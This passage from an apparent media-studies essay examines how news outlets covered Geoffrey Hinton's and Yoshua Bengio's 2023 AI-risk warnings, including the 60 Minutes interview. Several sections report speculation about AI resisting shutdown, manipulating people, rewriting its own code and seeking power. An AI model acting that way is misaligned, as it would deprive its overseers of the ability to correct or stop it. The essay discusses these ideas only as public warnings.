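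Hinton's resignation in May gave reporters both a news event and criticism from inside the AI industry. If he had retired at 75 with a few kind words about AI, the business pages would probably have reported it briefly. He had voiced criticism in an interview in March, but there was no event to report alongside it. The event and the criticism together may have had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

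Groeling and Baum's method could test this idea more directly. A researcher could collect the public comments that AI scientists made about risk in the spring of 2023, from lectures, podcasts and conference recordings. They could then code which comments criticised the speaker's own side, which came with a resignation or another event, and which ones newspapers quoted. Until then, the evidence that journalists favour defectors comes mainly from politics, and applying it to scientists remains an analogy.

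### Whether it was a media storm

The coverage also spread partly because newsrooms follow one another, especially during a media storm. In *Two faces of media attention*, a 2014 study of American and Belgian news, the political scientists Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave defined a storm as a sharp rise in coverage of a subject, which then takes up at least 20 per cent of an outlet's news over a rolling seven-day period. One very heavy day can push several overlapping periods above that threshold, so the average over a storm can be lower than 20 per cent.

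To meet this standard, a newspaper that runs six front-page stories a day would need at least nine of its 42 front-page stories in a week to be about the same subject. Metz's article would count as one. Hinton's resignation alone is very unlikely to have met the standard in any general newspaper.

AI as a whole is a better candidate, but the figures from Ryazanov and colleagues do not suggest a storm either. Their average of 842 articles a month after ChatGPT's launch, spread over 18 news sites, comes to about 47 per site each month, or roughly one and a half a day. That would be 20 per cent of a site's output only if the site published about eight stories a day. Their search probably missed some articles, and a half-year average might not show a busy week in May. They also did not count articles on other subjects, so nobody can calculate AI's share of the news from their data. The steady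 coverage since November would also make it harder for May to qualify, because a storm has to be a sudden rise.

Researchers also disagree about how much a definition should specify about the cause of the coverage. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023), a study of how media storms develop, defines a "news wave" as a rise in coverage relative to the number of events. In 2005, the Dutch media researcher Peter Vasterman used the term "media hype" more narrowly, for a self-reinforcing process in which news production itself leads to more articles about an issue. The definition of a media storm does not require any particular mechanism. The coverage of Hinton could therefore have reinforced itself as Vasterman described without being large enough to count as a storm.

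There is fairly good evidence that coverage of Hinton's resignation led to more coverage. The resignation led to several interviews, which other outlets turned into further stories. In August, for example, outlets were still publishing articles about the argument that followed Tapper's question about Gebru. The later stories also added new material. Taylor had a new explanation from Hinton of how machines might overtake people, and the Associated Press had Google's confirmation and the views of two people who were worried about present harms.

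What *When it Rains, it Pours* calls a lowering of the gatekeeping threshold may partly explain this growth. Galtung and Ruge made the similar point that it takes less to keep a subject in the headlines than to get it there. Prakash quoted Hinton's March interview within hours of Metz's article, although few outlets had used it in the previous five weeks.

A media storm has to last at least a week, according to *What Is a Media Storm?*, a UC Davis article about newer research by Boydstun and others on why some events set off sustained coverage while very similar ones do not. News outlets were still reporting new remarks by Hinton a week after he resigned, including his comparison of AI with climate change. At the end of the month, he and Bengio were among those who signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which gave reporters another event to cover.

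## Bengio's warnings in 2023, without a resignation

Bengio had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and warned about AI in the same months, but he had no employer like Google to leave, so reporters could not write that he had given up a job in order to speak. He was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the AI research institute he founded there. He did have business ties. *Entraîner l'actualité*, a study of AI in the Canadian press by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, reports that he co-founded the company Element AI in 2016 and became a consultant to ServiceNow, the American firm that bought it in 2020.

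### The pause letter

On 29 March 2023, four days after CBS broadcast its interview with Hinton, news outlets reported on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. More than 1,000 signatories, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The same institute had organised the open letter of January 2015, when headlines named Musk and Hawking but no AI researcher. The headlines in 2023 were much the same. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) also began its first sentence with Musk's name, and the Utah station KSL illustrated its reprint with a photograph of him. The New York Times ran a nearly identical headline, *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I*. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, added a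 second famous businessman. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ credited experts in its headline, *Experts urge pause on training powerful AI systems* (2023), but began its summary with Musk. Quartz did name Bengio near the top, after Musk, Wozniak and Russell.

Mila's announcement, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, named Bengio first, but Mila is his own institute. Radio-Canada, Canada's French-language public broadcaster, interviewed him about the proposed pause, while the *Globe and Mail* of Toronto put Musk's name, not Bengio's, in the web address of its article on the letter.

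Two months later, reporters still thought of the open letter as Musk's. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, Meyer (2023) reminded *Fortune*'s readers of the earlier letter that Musk, Wozniak and "a bunch of other tech luminaries" had signed.

The letter therefore brought Bengio less attention than his Turing Award might suggest, as editors focused on the best-known signatory. The letter also does not seem to have made Bengio's own fears a major story in April, at least outside Canada. This makes it harder to argue that the letter alone would have put Hinton on the front page in May.

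Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) objected on 20 April, in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, that reporters covering the letter had concentrated too much on alarming visions of what AI could become. They thought this overshadowed present harms such as the exploitation of workers, racism and disinformation. They also criticised Bengio, who had warned that AI could destabilise democracy and the world order, for helping to steer the debate towards these visions.

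### An essay with no event attached

On 22 May Bengio published an essay on his website about how "rogue" AI systems might arise, meaning systems that act on their own and could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. He argued that human brains are biological machines, so a machine of human-level intelligence must be possible. A computer that could learn as well as a person would probably overtake people, because it could take in more information and share what it learned with other computers. It could be dangerous if it also pursued its own goals and those goals did not include human well-being. People might deliberately give it a harmful goal, or it might use harmful means to pursue a goal that had seemed innocent.

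The essay explained the danger much more fully than any headline could, but news reports about it are hard to find. It resembles the imaginary technical report scored earlier, in the version with a well-known author. Because it was a blog post, no outlet had an exclusive interview to advertise, and it was not tied to any event. A reporter would also have had to explain several steps of reasoning before reaching the alarming conclusion.

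### Twenty-two words and 350 names

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning, short enough to print in full. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

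The Center for AI Safety wanted the scientists to come first. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) began "Top AI Scientists Warn", and the opening sentence named Hinton and Bengio before any company chief. Most news outlets reversed that order. Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), in the *New York Times*, opened with industry leaders warning about the technology they were building. Zahn's *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023), for ABC News, attributed the warning to "business leaders and public figures".

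The other reports varied more. The Associated Press's *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) gave science and industry equal prominence. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) ran under a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) was openly about the companies. Popular Science's headline, *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, attributed the statement to the industry as a whole.

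| Source | Who the headline credits | Who the source names or pictures first |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (press release) | Top AI scientists | Hinton, Bengio |
| Roose | Industry leaders | Executives of three AI companies |
| Zahn | AI leaders | Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
| Associated Press | Experts | Altman, Hinton |
| Los Angeles Times | Prominent AI leaders | Altman |
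| Meyer | Altman | Altman |
| IT Brew | AI CEOs | Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Popular Science | Big Tech | Hinton, Altman |

None of the seven news headlines names Hinton or Bengio. The sample is small and unsystematic, but useful because every newsroom had the same sentence and could read the same press release. Two of Harcup and O'Neill's news values help to explain the choice. Chief executives of large AI companies belong to the power elite, and Altman was already in the news for testifying to the United States Senate on 16 May.

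The executives also seemed to be speaking against their own interests. IT Brew began by noting that the signatories included the leaders of companies developing "the very technology they're cautioning against". By that standard this was a story about defection, though a stranger one than Hinton's because the executives were still running their companies.

Critics doubted that the executives sacrificed anything by signing the statement. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight. The text gives this objection some support, because it did not ask signatories to do anything, whereas the pause letter had asked companies to stop a particular kind of work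 for six months. In Baum and Groeling's terms, the statement may have been cheap talk that looked costly. Neither Hinton nor Bengio had a company to promote, but their signatures appeared in the same story.

When reporters picked out one scientist, they tended to pick Hinton. The Associated Press named him immediately after Altman and called him the godfather of AI. Goudarzi (2023), writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed Altman, Hassabis and Hinton. *Popular Science* put Hinton first and did not mention Bengio. The two men had won the same prize and signed the same one-sentence statement on the same day. The obvious difference was that Hinton had left Google four weeks earlier, a departure that was widely publicized. But he was also older and more famous, and the press release named him first, so his resignation can't explain all of the extra attention he received.

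Bengio's name was also valuable in appeals to other experts. In *Doom Inc*, an investigation by the Canadian business news site The Logic, one signatory of the pause letter recalls receiving an email from Max Tegmark two months later with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". The Logic presents such emails as part of a well-funded campaign to persuade the public that AI is an existential risk. Tegmark evidently expected the two scientists to impress other experts, whereas editors writing for a general audience preferred the people who ran the companies.

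### The interview about feeling "lost"

Bengio was not the main subject of a widely repeated story until 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, when the BBC published *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. He told the BBC that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. He wanted governments to register companies that build AI products, and he wanted the people who work on them to have ethical training. He also did not think armed forces should have AI powers.

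The story spread within hours. The British radio station LBC published *'I feel lost'* (2023) at 11.24 that morning. *Fortune* in New York had its own version, Pringle's *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (2023), by 11.47 London time. The Saudi Gazette ran the BBC's text the same day as *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* (2023). Two sentences in the LBC report also appear in City AM's *AI 'godfather' feels 'lost' over life's work*, so both newsrooms probably used the same agency copy. As with Hawking's BBC interview in 2014, outlets could run the story without speaking to the scientist. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many did.

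LBC and City AM connected the interview to the extinction statement in their opening sentences. The statement therefore served as a news peg for Bengio, although headlines about the statement had not named him.

Reporters also tied the interview to Hinton. The BBC called Bengio the second of AI's three "godfathers" to voice concerns about its direction. That order is correct counting from Hinton's CBS interview, but Bengio had signed the pause letter a month before Hinton's resignation became public. The technology site Futurism labelled its report "Godfather Part II". The Batch had reported Hinton's departure under a headline about his regrets. It then ran *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, which introduced Bengio as another pioneer who regretted his life's work.

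The headlines became more emotional as the story spread. Bengio was quoted as saying "You could say I feel lost", and the BBC's headline connected this feeling to his life's work. *Fortune*'s headline changed it to "regrets", and Landymore's article in Futurism went further with the title *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*.

Bengio disliked the BBC's headline, much as Hinton had disliked part of Metz's article. In August, he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023) that he had never made the statement in the headline and had been trying to describe a psychological challenge he was facing. He may have been objecting to the part about his life's work, since the BBC had put only the word "lost" in quotation marks. By then, the outlets that had copied the headline had moved on to other stories.

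Bengio's BBC interview might score the same five points on Harcup and O'Neill's list as Hinton's CBS interview in March, and neither man had resigned from anything when he spoke. Yet few outlets repeated Hinton's remark at the time, while outlets across the Atlantic picked up Bengio's interview within a morning.

The list cannot explain that difference because it treats all follow-ups as equal. Bengio's interview followed a front-page story about a founder of the field who had turned against it, and came a day after a warning about human extinction. The BBC also based its headline on Bengio's doubts, while CBS had not done so with Hinton's.

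The remorse also mattered, because a scientist who regrets his life's work is breaking with his own side even if he keeps his job. Bengio was a professor with no employer to leave, but the headlines made him seem close to a defector, a description he rejected. The interview therefore doesn't clearly show whether a famous scientist can make news without defecting. It does show that Bengio didn't need to resign to make news, at least after someone else had.

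### Why reporters kept calling the same people

Bengio could get an interview with the BBC partly because journalists return to a small number of experts. The best measurement of this habit is *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The researchers selected the 150 most cited academics in Britain, and the same number in the United States, who described themselves on Google Scholar as specialists in AI or a related field. They later excluded one British scholar for lack of reliable data. They then searched coverage from September 1980 to September 2019 in 34 British and 80 American news outlets for each name together with words related to AI.

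| Group | Share of UK news mentions | Share of UK citations | Share of US news mentions | Share of US citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70.0% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| With industry ties (20 UK, 29 US) | 56.6% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 19.3% |
| Women (10 UK, 8 US) | 1.4% | 5.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% |
| Never mentioned (92 UK, 84 US) | 0% | 54.7% | 0% | 52.1% |

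More than half of these highly cited researchers never appeared in the news. Across both countries, only twelve had more than 30 mentions, and nine of the twelve had strong ties to industry. Two of them were philosophers.

Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how often other academics cite a researcher and how often the news mentions them. Scientific standing could still matter, because everyone in the sample was already among the most cited people in the field. An obscure lecturer might get far fewer calls from journalists. The British result also only just missed the usual threshold for significance, with a p-value of 0.06 against 0.05.

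The strongest predictor of mentions was being employed by a company. Using a statistical model that accounted for citations, gender, discipline and career length, they estimated that researchers with industry ties received 34.6 times as many mentions as others in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States. They warn that the model's estimates are highly uncertain. Its standard errors imply 95 per cent ranges of roughly 11 to 108 times for Britain and 9 to 48 times for the United States.

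Simple averages give smaller ratios. In Britain, the 20 researchers with industry ties averaged 2.8 per cent of all mentions each, and the other 129 averaged about 0.34 per cent, a ratio of about 8. The ratio for the United States is about 11. Researchers with industry ties were mentioned more by either method, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

It is also unclear whether researchers become famous because they work for large companies or were famous before they were hired. Large companies have press offices that promote their researchers, and one British journalist told Brennen and colleagues that at least one email mentioning AI arrived every day. But companies also hire academics who are already well known, and another journalist complained that DeepMind had "bought up everybody". Hinton's career fits the second explanation, since he joined Google in 2013, after the 2012 image-recognition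 network had made his reputation.

The evidence on gender is weaker still. Women made up 6 per cent of the researchers (18 of 300) and received 6.7 per cent of the mentions. In the American model, being a woman was associated with about four times as many mentions, but the estimate ranges from almost no difference to sixteen times as many. In the British model, being a woman was associated with fewer mentions, but the result was not statistically significant. With only eight American and ten British women, one or two frequently quoted people could produce either result. The study clearly shows that few of the researchers journalists could choose from were women, but it doesn't establish whether journalists favoured the men in that group.

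Neither Hinton nor Bengio appears by name in the study. Brennen and colleagues found their researchers by searching for academic email addresses ending in .ac.uk or .edu. Bengio's university uses a Canadian address, so the search very probably missed him. It may have included Hinton, because computer scientists at Toronto have addresses ending in .edu. The percentages therefore describe how journalists chose AI experts in general and don't measure either man's coverage.

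The interviews with 17 British technology journalists help explain the concentration. Reporters on deadline need someone who replies quickly and says something usable, and looking for a new expert takes time and may yield nothing. One journalist said that broadcasters stick with a person who has "a plausible manner", perhaps for too long. Reporters also take names from other outlets' stories, and some admitted reusing the quotations. One appearance in the news therefore makes another more likely, even if the researcher does nothing further.

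### Bengio in the Canadian press before 2023

Canadian evidence shows that this had already happened to Bengio. Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues collected 7,244 articles about AI published between 2012 and 2021 in *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's*. They used software to pick out the names of people and organisations, and interviewed 14 journalists.

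Bengio's name appeared 491 times in 344 of the articles, or nearly 5 per cent of them. Hinton's appeared 190 times in 117, and LeCun's 24 times in 15. Bengio appeared more in French-language papers and Hinton more in English-language ones. Bengio's count included uses of his surname alone, so some may refer to his brother Samy, also a well-known AI researcher, but hardly enough to change the ranking. Most of the people mentioned more often than these scientists were politicians and technology executives such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

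The journalists gave reasons like those of their British colleagues. One freelancer said they were paid 200 dollars for a column that might take two days. For an article due the next day, the same journalist would call a contact who was likely to answer. Another found it hard to stay critical with someone like Bengio, who explained the subject well and understood it far better than any reporter could. Journalists also consulted him on matters outside his research. In 2020 he gave interviews about how the Quebec government should persuade people to use a Covid-19 tracing app that his institute had developed.

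Most of this coverage was not about danger. Dandurand and colleagues describe the Canadian press as generally optimistic about technology, and found that nearly 45 per cent of the French-language articles ran in the business pages. Bengio had campaigned against autonomous weapons, but reporters mostly used him to explain what AI could do and why it mattered to the economy. They mentioned Hawking more than any other critic of AI, 71 times in 63 articles. They mentioned the Terminator 79 times and Yves Gingras, a Montreal historian of science who thought journalists had been naive about AI, eight times.

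Bengio was therefore an elite source for years before he warned of catastrophe, so his warnings cannot explain why reporters called him. His long record of promoting AI may have made the warnings more surprising. His case only partly fits the complaint of Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge that the press neglects critical voices, because reporters in 2023 did give space to a critic, though he was one of the computer scientists they already knew.

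Bengio was a familiar source, but that was not enough to make him the main story. By the end of 2021 he had appeared in nearly three times as many of these Canadian articles as Hinton. Yet the *Globe and Mail* associated the pause letter with Musk, and international outlets gave Bengio his own headline only after Hinton had left Google.

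## The 60 Minutes interview of October 2023

By October 2023, five months after his resignation, Hinton had explained his fears to many reporters. On 8 October CBS broadcast a new interview with him on *60 Minutes*, a weekly programme of reports and interviews. Several outlets reported the interview as news, although he announced nothing and much of what he said was familiar.

### The segment from start to finish

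The correspondent, Scott Pelley, begins by telling viewers that whether they think AI will save the world or end it, they "have Geoffrey Hinton to thank". Within 40 seconds, he says the machines could take over. CBS's profile of Hinton in March had left his remark about extinction until near the end.

The running order below comes from the subtitles of 60 Minutes' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton* and from CBS News' transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). The last column shows which of Harcup and O'Neill's news values a coder might find in each part.

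| Time | What viewers saw | News values |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Pelley credits Hinton with changing the world and announces a warning | Celebrity, magnitude, bad news |
| 0:48 | Short questions on whether AI understands, is conscious and will surpass people | Surprise |
| 1:40 | Hinton's career, including the supervisor who told him to drop neural networks | Surprise |
| 3:02 | Robots that taught themselves to play football | Audio-visuals |
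| 5:23 | AI that rewrites its own code and talks people out of switching it off | Bad news |
| 6:12 | Hinton's ancestors, his father and his retirement | Entertainment |
| 7:37 | A story written by Google's chatbot Bard | Entertainment |
| 8:52 | Hinton tests GPT-4 with a riddle about house painting | Entertainment, surprise |
| Last four minutes | Benefits in health care, then unemployment and other harms | Good news, bad news |
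| Closing | A possible takeover, Robert Oppenheimer, and "we just don't know" | Magnitude, bad news |

Pelley mentions AI's "enormous good" before its dangers in the opening, but the benefits get little time. Hinton describes them in only one area, health care, late in the segment. Asked about the risks, he starts with mass unemployment. Pelley then covers fake news, bias in hiring and policing, and battlefield robots in a single sentence of narration. By contrast, he asks four questions in a row about safety and an AI takeover.

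Some of Pelley's questions sound sceptical. He asks why nobody knows exactly how AI works when people designed it, why people could not just turn it off, and why machines would want to take over. Hinton answers the last question by saying that it may not happen, but that it isn't clear people can stop machines from wanting to take over. In May he had told Taylor's readers that machines which set their own subgoals might decide they needed more power, but viewers of *60 Minutes* did not hear that reason.

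Pelley did not ask on air how likely an AI takeover was or whether other researchers agreed. He named Yann LeCun and Bengio as Hinton's fellow prizewinners, but did not mention that LeCun, unlike Bengio, had publicly dismissed the idea of a takeover.

Pelley also left out why Hinton had left Google. In May, CBS had run the headline *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (CBS News, 2023), which also gave his reason, to talk about the dangers. In October, Pelley said only that Hinton had "recently retired" after "ten happy years at Google". He added that Hinton had no regrets, because of AI's potential for good. The October interview therefore included neither the break with Google nor the remorse that had featured in May's headlines.

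Hinton's March interview might have scored five points on the list of fifteen news values. The October segment could add celebrity, entertainment, audio-visuals and good news, for a total of nine. CBS was responsible for most of the difference. It reused film of football-playing robots that *60 Minutes* had first shown in April, and Pelley told viewers that Hinton had not worked on the robots. Any interviewer could have covered Hinton's family and early struggles years earlier. The score therefore measures how CBS told the story, and John Hartley objected to inferring news values from finished stories for this reason.

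CBS News' web article *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence* includes a milder remark that was not in the broadcast, in which Hinton recommends "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread". 60 Minutes listed the video as *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023), a title that mentions the danger, as neither of the network's March headlines had.

### The audience, the football and the war

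TVLine's *Ratings* reported a preliminary audience of 9.4 million for the programme, and the TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 10/8/23* (2023) later reported 9.68 million. Both figures are a little above the previous season's average of close to nine million (Bauder, 2023, *'60 Minutes' will air for 90 minutes in the fall*).

Hinton can't take much credit for the extra viewers. CBS had been showing American football, and 23.13 million people watched the end of a game that ran past seven o'clock. Adweek, a trade magazine, reported that the season's first edition, three weeks earlier and also after football, drew nearly 11.4 million viewers. It reported an audience of 7.3 million for the week after Hinton's interview, when there was no football doubleheader, even though Pelley was interviewing President Biden about a new war. These figures are averages for whole programmes. Hinton appeared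 first, straight after the football, so his segment may have had an above-average audience, but nobody seems to have published a separate figure.

Hamas attacked Israel the day before the broadcast, starting a war. That Sunday morning, CBS's political programme *Face the Nation* led with a report from Tel Aviv and interviews with the Israeli ambassador and the American secretary of state. That evening's *60 Minutes* did not cover Israel. CBS's *Public Affairs Broadcasts* (2023), the network's programme log, lists four stories: Hinton, a retiring general, a sports agent and 3D-printed houses. The edition was the season's first 90-minute one, and CBS had announced it weeks ahead. A week later, the programme opened with Biden and a rescue from a kibbutz.

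The interview was not tied to a news event, so it would have made as much sense a week earlier or later. That suited a programme prepared in advance, but it also meant that other newsrooms could easily have ignored the interview while they covered the attack, and some probably did. It is impossible to say how much coverage Hinton lost to the war without knowing what editors would have printed in a quieter week.

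### What other outlets quoted

Fortune published its account on Tuesday morning. Its headline, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023), came from Hinton's answer about switching machines off. Hinton had told Pelley that AI would be good at persuading people because it would have learned from every novel ever written and "all the books by Machiavelli". Business Insider's *A 'godfather of AI' says he's worried about AI eventually manipulating humans* (2023) also took its headline from that answer and quoted the Machiavelli passage in full.

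Hinton had been using that line since the week he left Google. TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*, a report from early May, quotes him telling a conference that AI would learn to manipulate people from novels and "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". Reporters could have run nearly the same headline five months earlier, but the October broadcast gave them a date and a well-known programme to cite.

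Other outlets highlighted the remark about AI rewriting its own code, which DP Tribune's syndicated *'Godfather of AI,' ex-Google researcher* (2023) put in its headline. In India, BOOM's headline, *'Godfather of AI', Geoffrey Hinton Warns Of AI Escaping Human Control*, focused on the fear of AI escaping control. Hinton's own university highlighted his closing thought that humanity might be at a turning point. U of T News' *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023) also referred to an "existential threat", whereas the university's item on his March interview had left out extinction.

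Some writers added a detail that Pelley had left out. Hogg wrote that Hinton had quit Google partly to speak out about the risks, and DP Tribune wrote that he had quit to warn about them. Reporters evidently still found the resignation useful after five months, even when the interview gave them no reason to mention it. Hogg also connected Hinton more closely to the product he was warning about by writing that he had helped to build Bard, while Pelley had said only that some of his research led to such chatbots.

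Business Insider sent Hinton further questions of its own. In his reply, which the article placed well below its headline, he said that AI might become a real threat in five to 20 years, that it could take much longer, and that "it is still possible that the threat will not materialize".

Nobody appears to have counted the articles about the interview. The coverage looks thinner than in May, when several outlets rushed to interview Hinton themselves.

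### Frances Haugen's documents

Two years earlier, on 3 October 2021, Pelley had interviewed another former technology company employee on *60 Minutes*. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had left Facebook that spring, had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. The *Wall Street Journal* had been publishing stories based on them since mid-September without naming her, and she revealed her identity in the interview.

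Haugen's edition had 10.3 million viewers, according to CBS News' *"60 Minutes" makes the top 10 in viewers and adults 25-54*, about 6 per cent more than Hinton's. The audience fell to 8.47 million a week later, according to CBS News' *"60 Minutes" makes the top 10 for the third straight week*. CBS News reported 11.02 million viewers the week after that, so Haugen's was not the most-watched edition of the month.

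Haugen differed from Hinton mainly in leaving other journalists more to report. She testified to a Senate subcommittee two days after the broadcast. Later that month a group of news organisations published their own stories from redacted copies of the documents that her lawyers had given to Congress. One reporter could write about Instagram's effect on teenage girls, another about Facebook's special treatment of famous users and a third about violence in countries where the company employed few moderators. They needed no further comment from Haugen, because they could compare the documents with Facebook's public statements and ask the company to explain the difference. Facebook disputed how reporters had interpreted its research, which gave them a dispute to report as well.

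Hinton's interview offered opinions rather than documents that reporters could investigate. They could quote it, look for somebody who disagreed, or ask him for more, as Business Insider did, but he replied with more opinions. No internal document could have proved his main claim, since it concerned machines that did not yet exist. Documents about what Google knew of the risks, or how it weighed them against competition from Microsoft, might have produced stories like Haugen's, but Hinton released none and was not accusing the company of hiding anything.

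It is hard to isolate the effect of Haugen's documents because her interview differed from Hinton's in other ways. She was new to viewers, while they might have seen Hinton several times that year. She described harms to people already using Facebook, and politicians of both American parties had been attacking the company for years. She also took a greater risk than Hinton by speaking, because she could have been sued for taking the documents.

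One advantage of Hinton's opinions was that they stayed usable for longer. CBS showed the interview again on 16 June 2024, under the title *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (CBS News), and had to change very little. Pelley now said "as we first reported last year", and Hinton was 76 and "retired" instead of 75 and "recently retired". Fortune (2024) was still quoting the Machiavelli passage that October, a year after the first broadcast. CBS has since reissued the segment from its archive as *Geoffrey Hinton* (CBS News).

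### Gary Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks are less capable than their supporters claim, criticized the interview in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* (Marcus), published within days of the broadcast. It is a transcript of the interview with his own interjections added, as if he had been in the room. He complains of "way too many softballs" and says he can't imagine a political interview so weakly researched.

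Marcus mainly objects to the claim that chatbots understand what they say. Hinton told Pelley that a system has to understand a sentence to predict its next word accurately. Marcus replies that a program with a large enough database could make fairly good predictions by looking up similar sentences, so good prediction does not prove understanding. He also lists failures that Pelley could have raised. Chatbots of the time claimed that two pounds of feathers weighed less than one pound of bricks, and one had recently invented a vote electing Liz Cheney as Speaker of the House. The programme showed GPT-4 solving the riddle about house painting but showed no chatbot making a mistake.

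Marcus found other openings that Pelley had missed:

- Hinton said AI systems have experiences "in the same sense as people do", then said they were probably not conscious. Marcus asks how both can be true.
- Hinton compared a chatbot's trillion connections with the brain's 100 trillion. Marcus objects that the two kinds of connection are too different to compare directly.
- Hinton said AI was already comparable with radiologists at understanding medical images. Marcus recalls his advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, and says that machines had replaced none of them in the seven years since.

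Marcus was most astonished by Bard's story. Pelley had given the chatbot six words, "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn", and said the result left him almost speechless. He did not tell viewers that the six words are a famous very short story, sometimes attributed to Ernest Hemingway. Marcus calls Bard's story a perfect example of parroting. That goes a little too far, because Bard wrote something longer than the prompt. But people have discussed the six-word story so often online that Bard had plenty to draw on, and viewers needed to know that to judge how inventive Bard was.

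Marcus is hardly a neutral critic, as he had been arguing with Hinton for 30 years and had appeared on *60 Minutes* as a sceptic about chatbots. He concludes that Hinton is wrong about some of the science but "right about what's at stake". Like Hinton, he worries about AI that writes code, about manipulation and about the lack of any guaranteed route to safety, although he fears people who misuse AI more than machines that seek power.

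Pelley can be defended because he was making a profile, which is meant to show who someone is and how he thinks. Disputing each claim would have made it a different programme. He also kept beginning his questions with "You believe", so viewers could tell that they were hearing one man's views. This defence works for most of the interview, including Hinton's odd remarks about experience and consciousness.

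It works less well where Pelley endorses a claim himself. He introduces the riddle with "To prove it," but one correct answer can't settle whether GPT-4 understands language. The opening line also credits Hinton with AI in general, though Marcus points out that the field held its founding conference when Hinton was eight. Hinton also wanted governments to regulate AI and ban military robots by treaty, which brings the interview closer to the political kind that Marcus had in mind.

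A profile can also include dissent, as when Metz wrote in May that many experts considered Hinton's fears hypothetical. CBS later used a different format. In CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), the correspondent David Pogue speaks to Hinton and others who are worried, then asks the AI researcher Andrew Ng whether to take such warnings seriously.

The interview's softness probably made it easier for others to reuse. Hogg and Business Insider both repeated the comparison of connections without quoting anyone who disputed it. But Pelley also made the interview less newsworthy in one respect by leaving out the critics, because an argument between two well-known scientists would have added conflict.

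### Why television prefers a person

Long before reporters took an interest in Hinton, researchers had studied why a few scientists appear in the media so often. In *The Visible Scientists* (1977), Rae Goodell examined a small group who were well known to the American public, including the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the chemist Linus Pauling. She found that they tended to work on a topic of current interest, be controversial, speak well, have a colourful image and have a credible scientific reputation. The first four characteristics make a scientist useful to journalists, and only the last depends mainly on what other scientists think.

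By October 2023, Hinton's story had five things that attract news coverage. AI was constantly in the news, his warnings divided his own field, he could express an abstract fear in a sentence about Machiavelli, and the Turing Award gave him a reputation. The fifth was colour, much of which Pelley supplied with the story of Hinton's father, a beetle expert who kept boxes of papers about beetles in his study and filed everything about his family in a smaller box labelled "Not insects".

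Declan Fahy's *The New Celebrity Scientists* (2015) helps to explain why a report about AI mentioned beetles. Fahy studied eight famous scientists, including Hawking, and found that the media presented their private lives together with their work, until each person came to stand for a set of ideas. The *60 Minutes* segment follows this pattern closely. Pelley spends about 85 seconds on Hinton's family, retirement and academic standing, compared with about 50 seconds on the preceding exchange about how AI might escape control and resist being switched off.

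Television has practical reasons for this preference. A crew can film a man laughing about his father, but not a future machine deciding that it needs more power. CBS had to borrow its robots from an unrelated project so viewers had something to watch while Pelley explained how neural networks learn. A life story also has a beginning and an end, and viewers can follow it without technical knowledge.

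Hinton's biography also gives audiences a reason to listen. In WBUR's *The 'Godfather of AI' says we can't afford to get it wrong* (2025), the radio host Meghna Chakrabarti told listeners that, given Hinton's position in the field, "your ears perk up" when he says his own creation could destroy humanity. She left the subject of doomsday until later in the programme because she wanted to discuss his work first, so that listeners would take his predictions more seriously.

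Goodell and Fahy both studied scientists who had already become famous, so their books share a weakness with the lists of news values. They can't show how many colourful, articulate scientists the media passed over. The media's preference for stories about people also can't explain why the October interview spread further than the one in March, if it did. CBS had built the March report around Hinton's life too, and he already had most of Goodell's five characteristics. In October he was better known, 60 Minutes was a far more prominent programme, and Pelley began with the warning.

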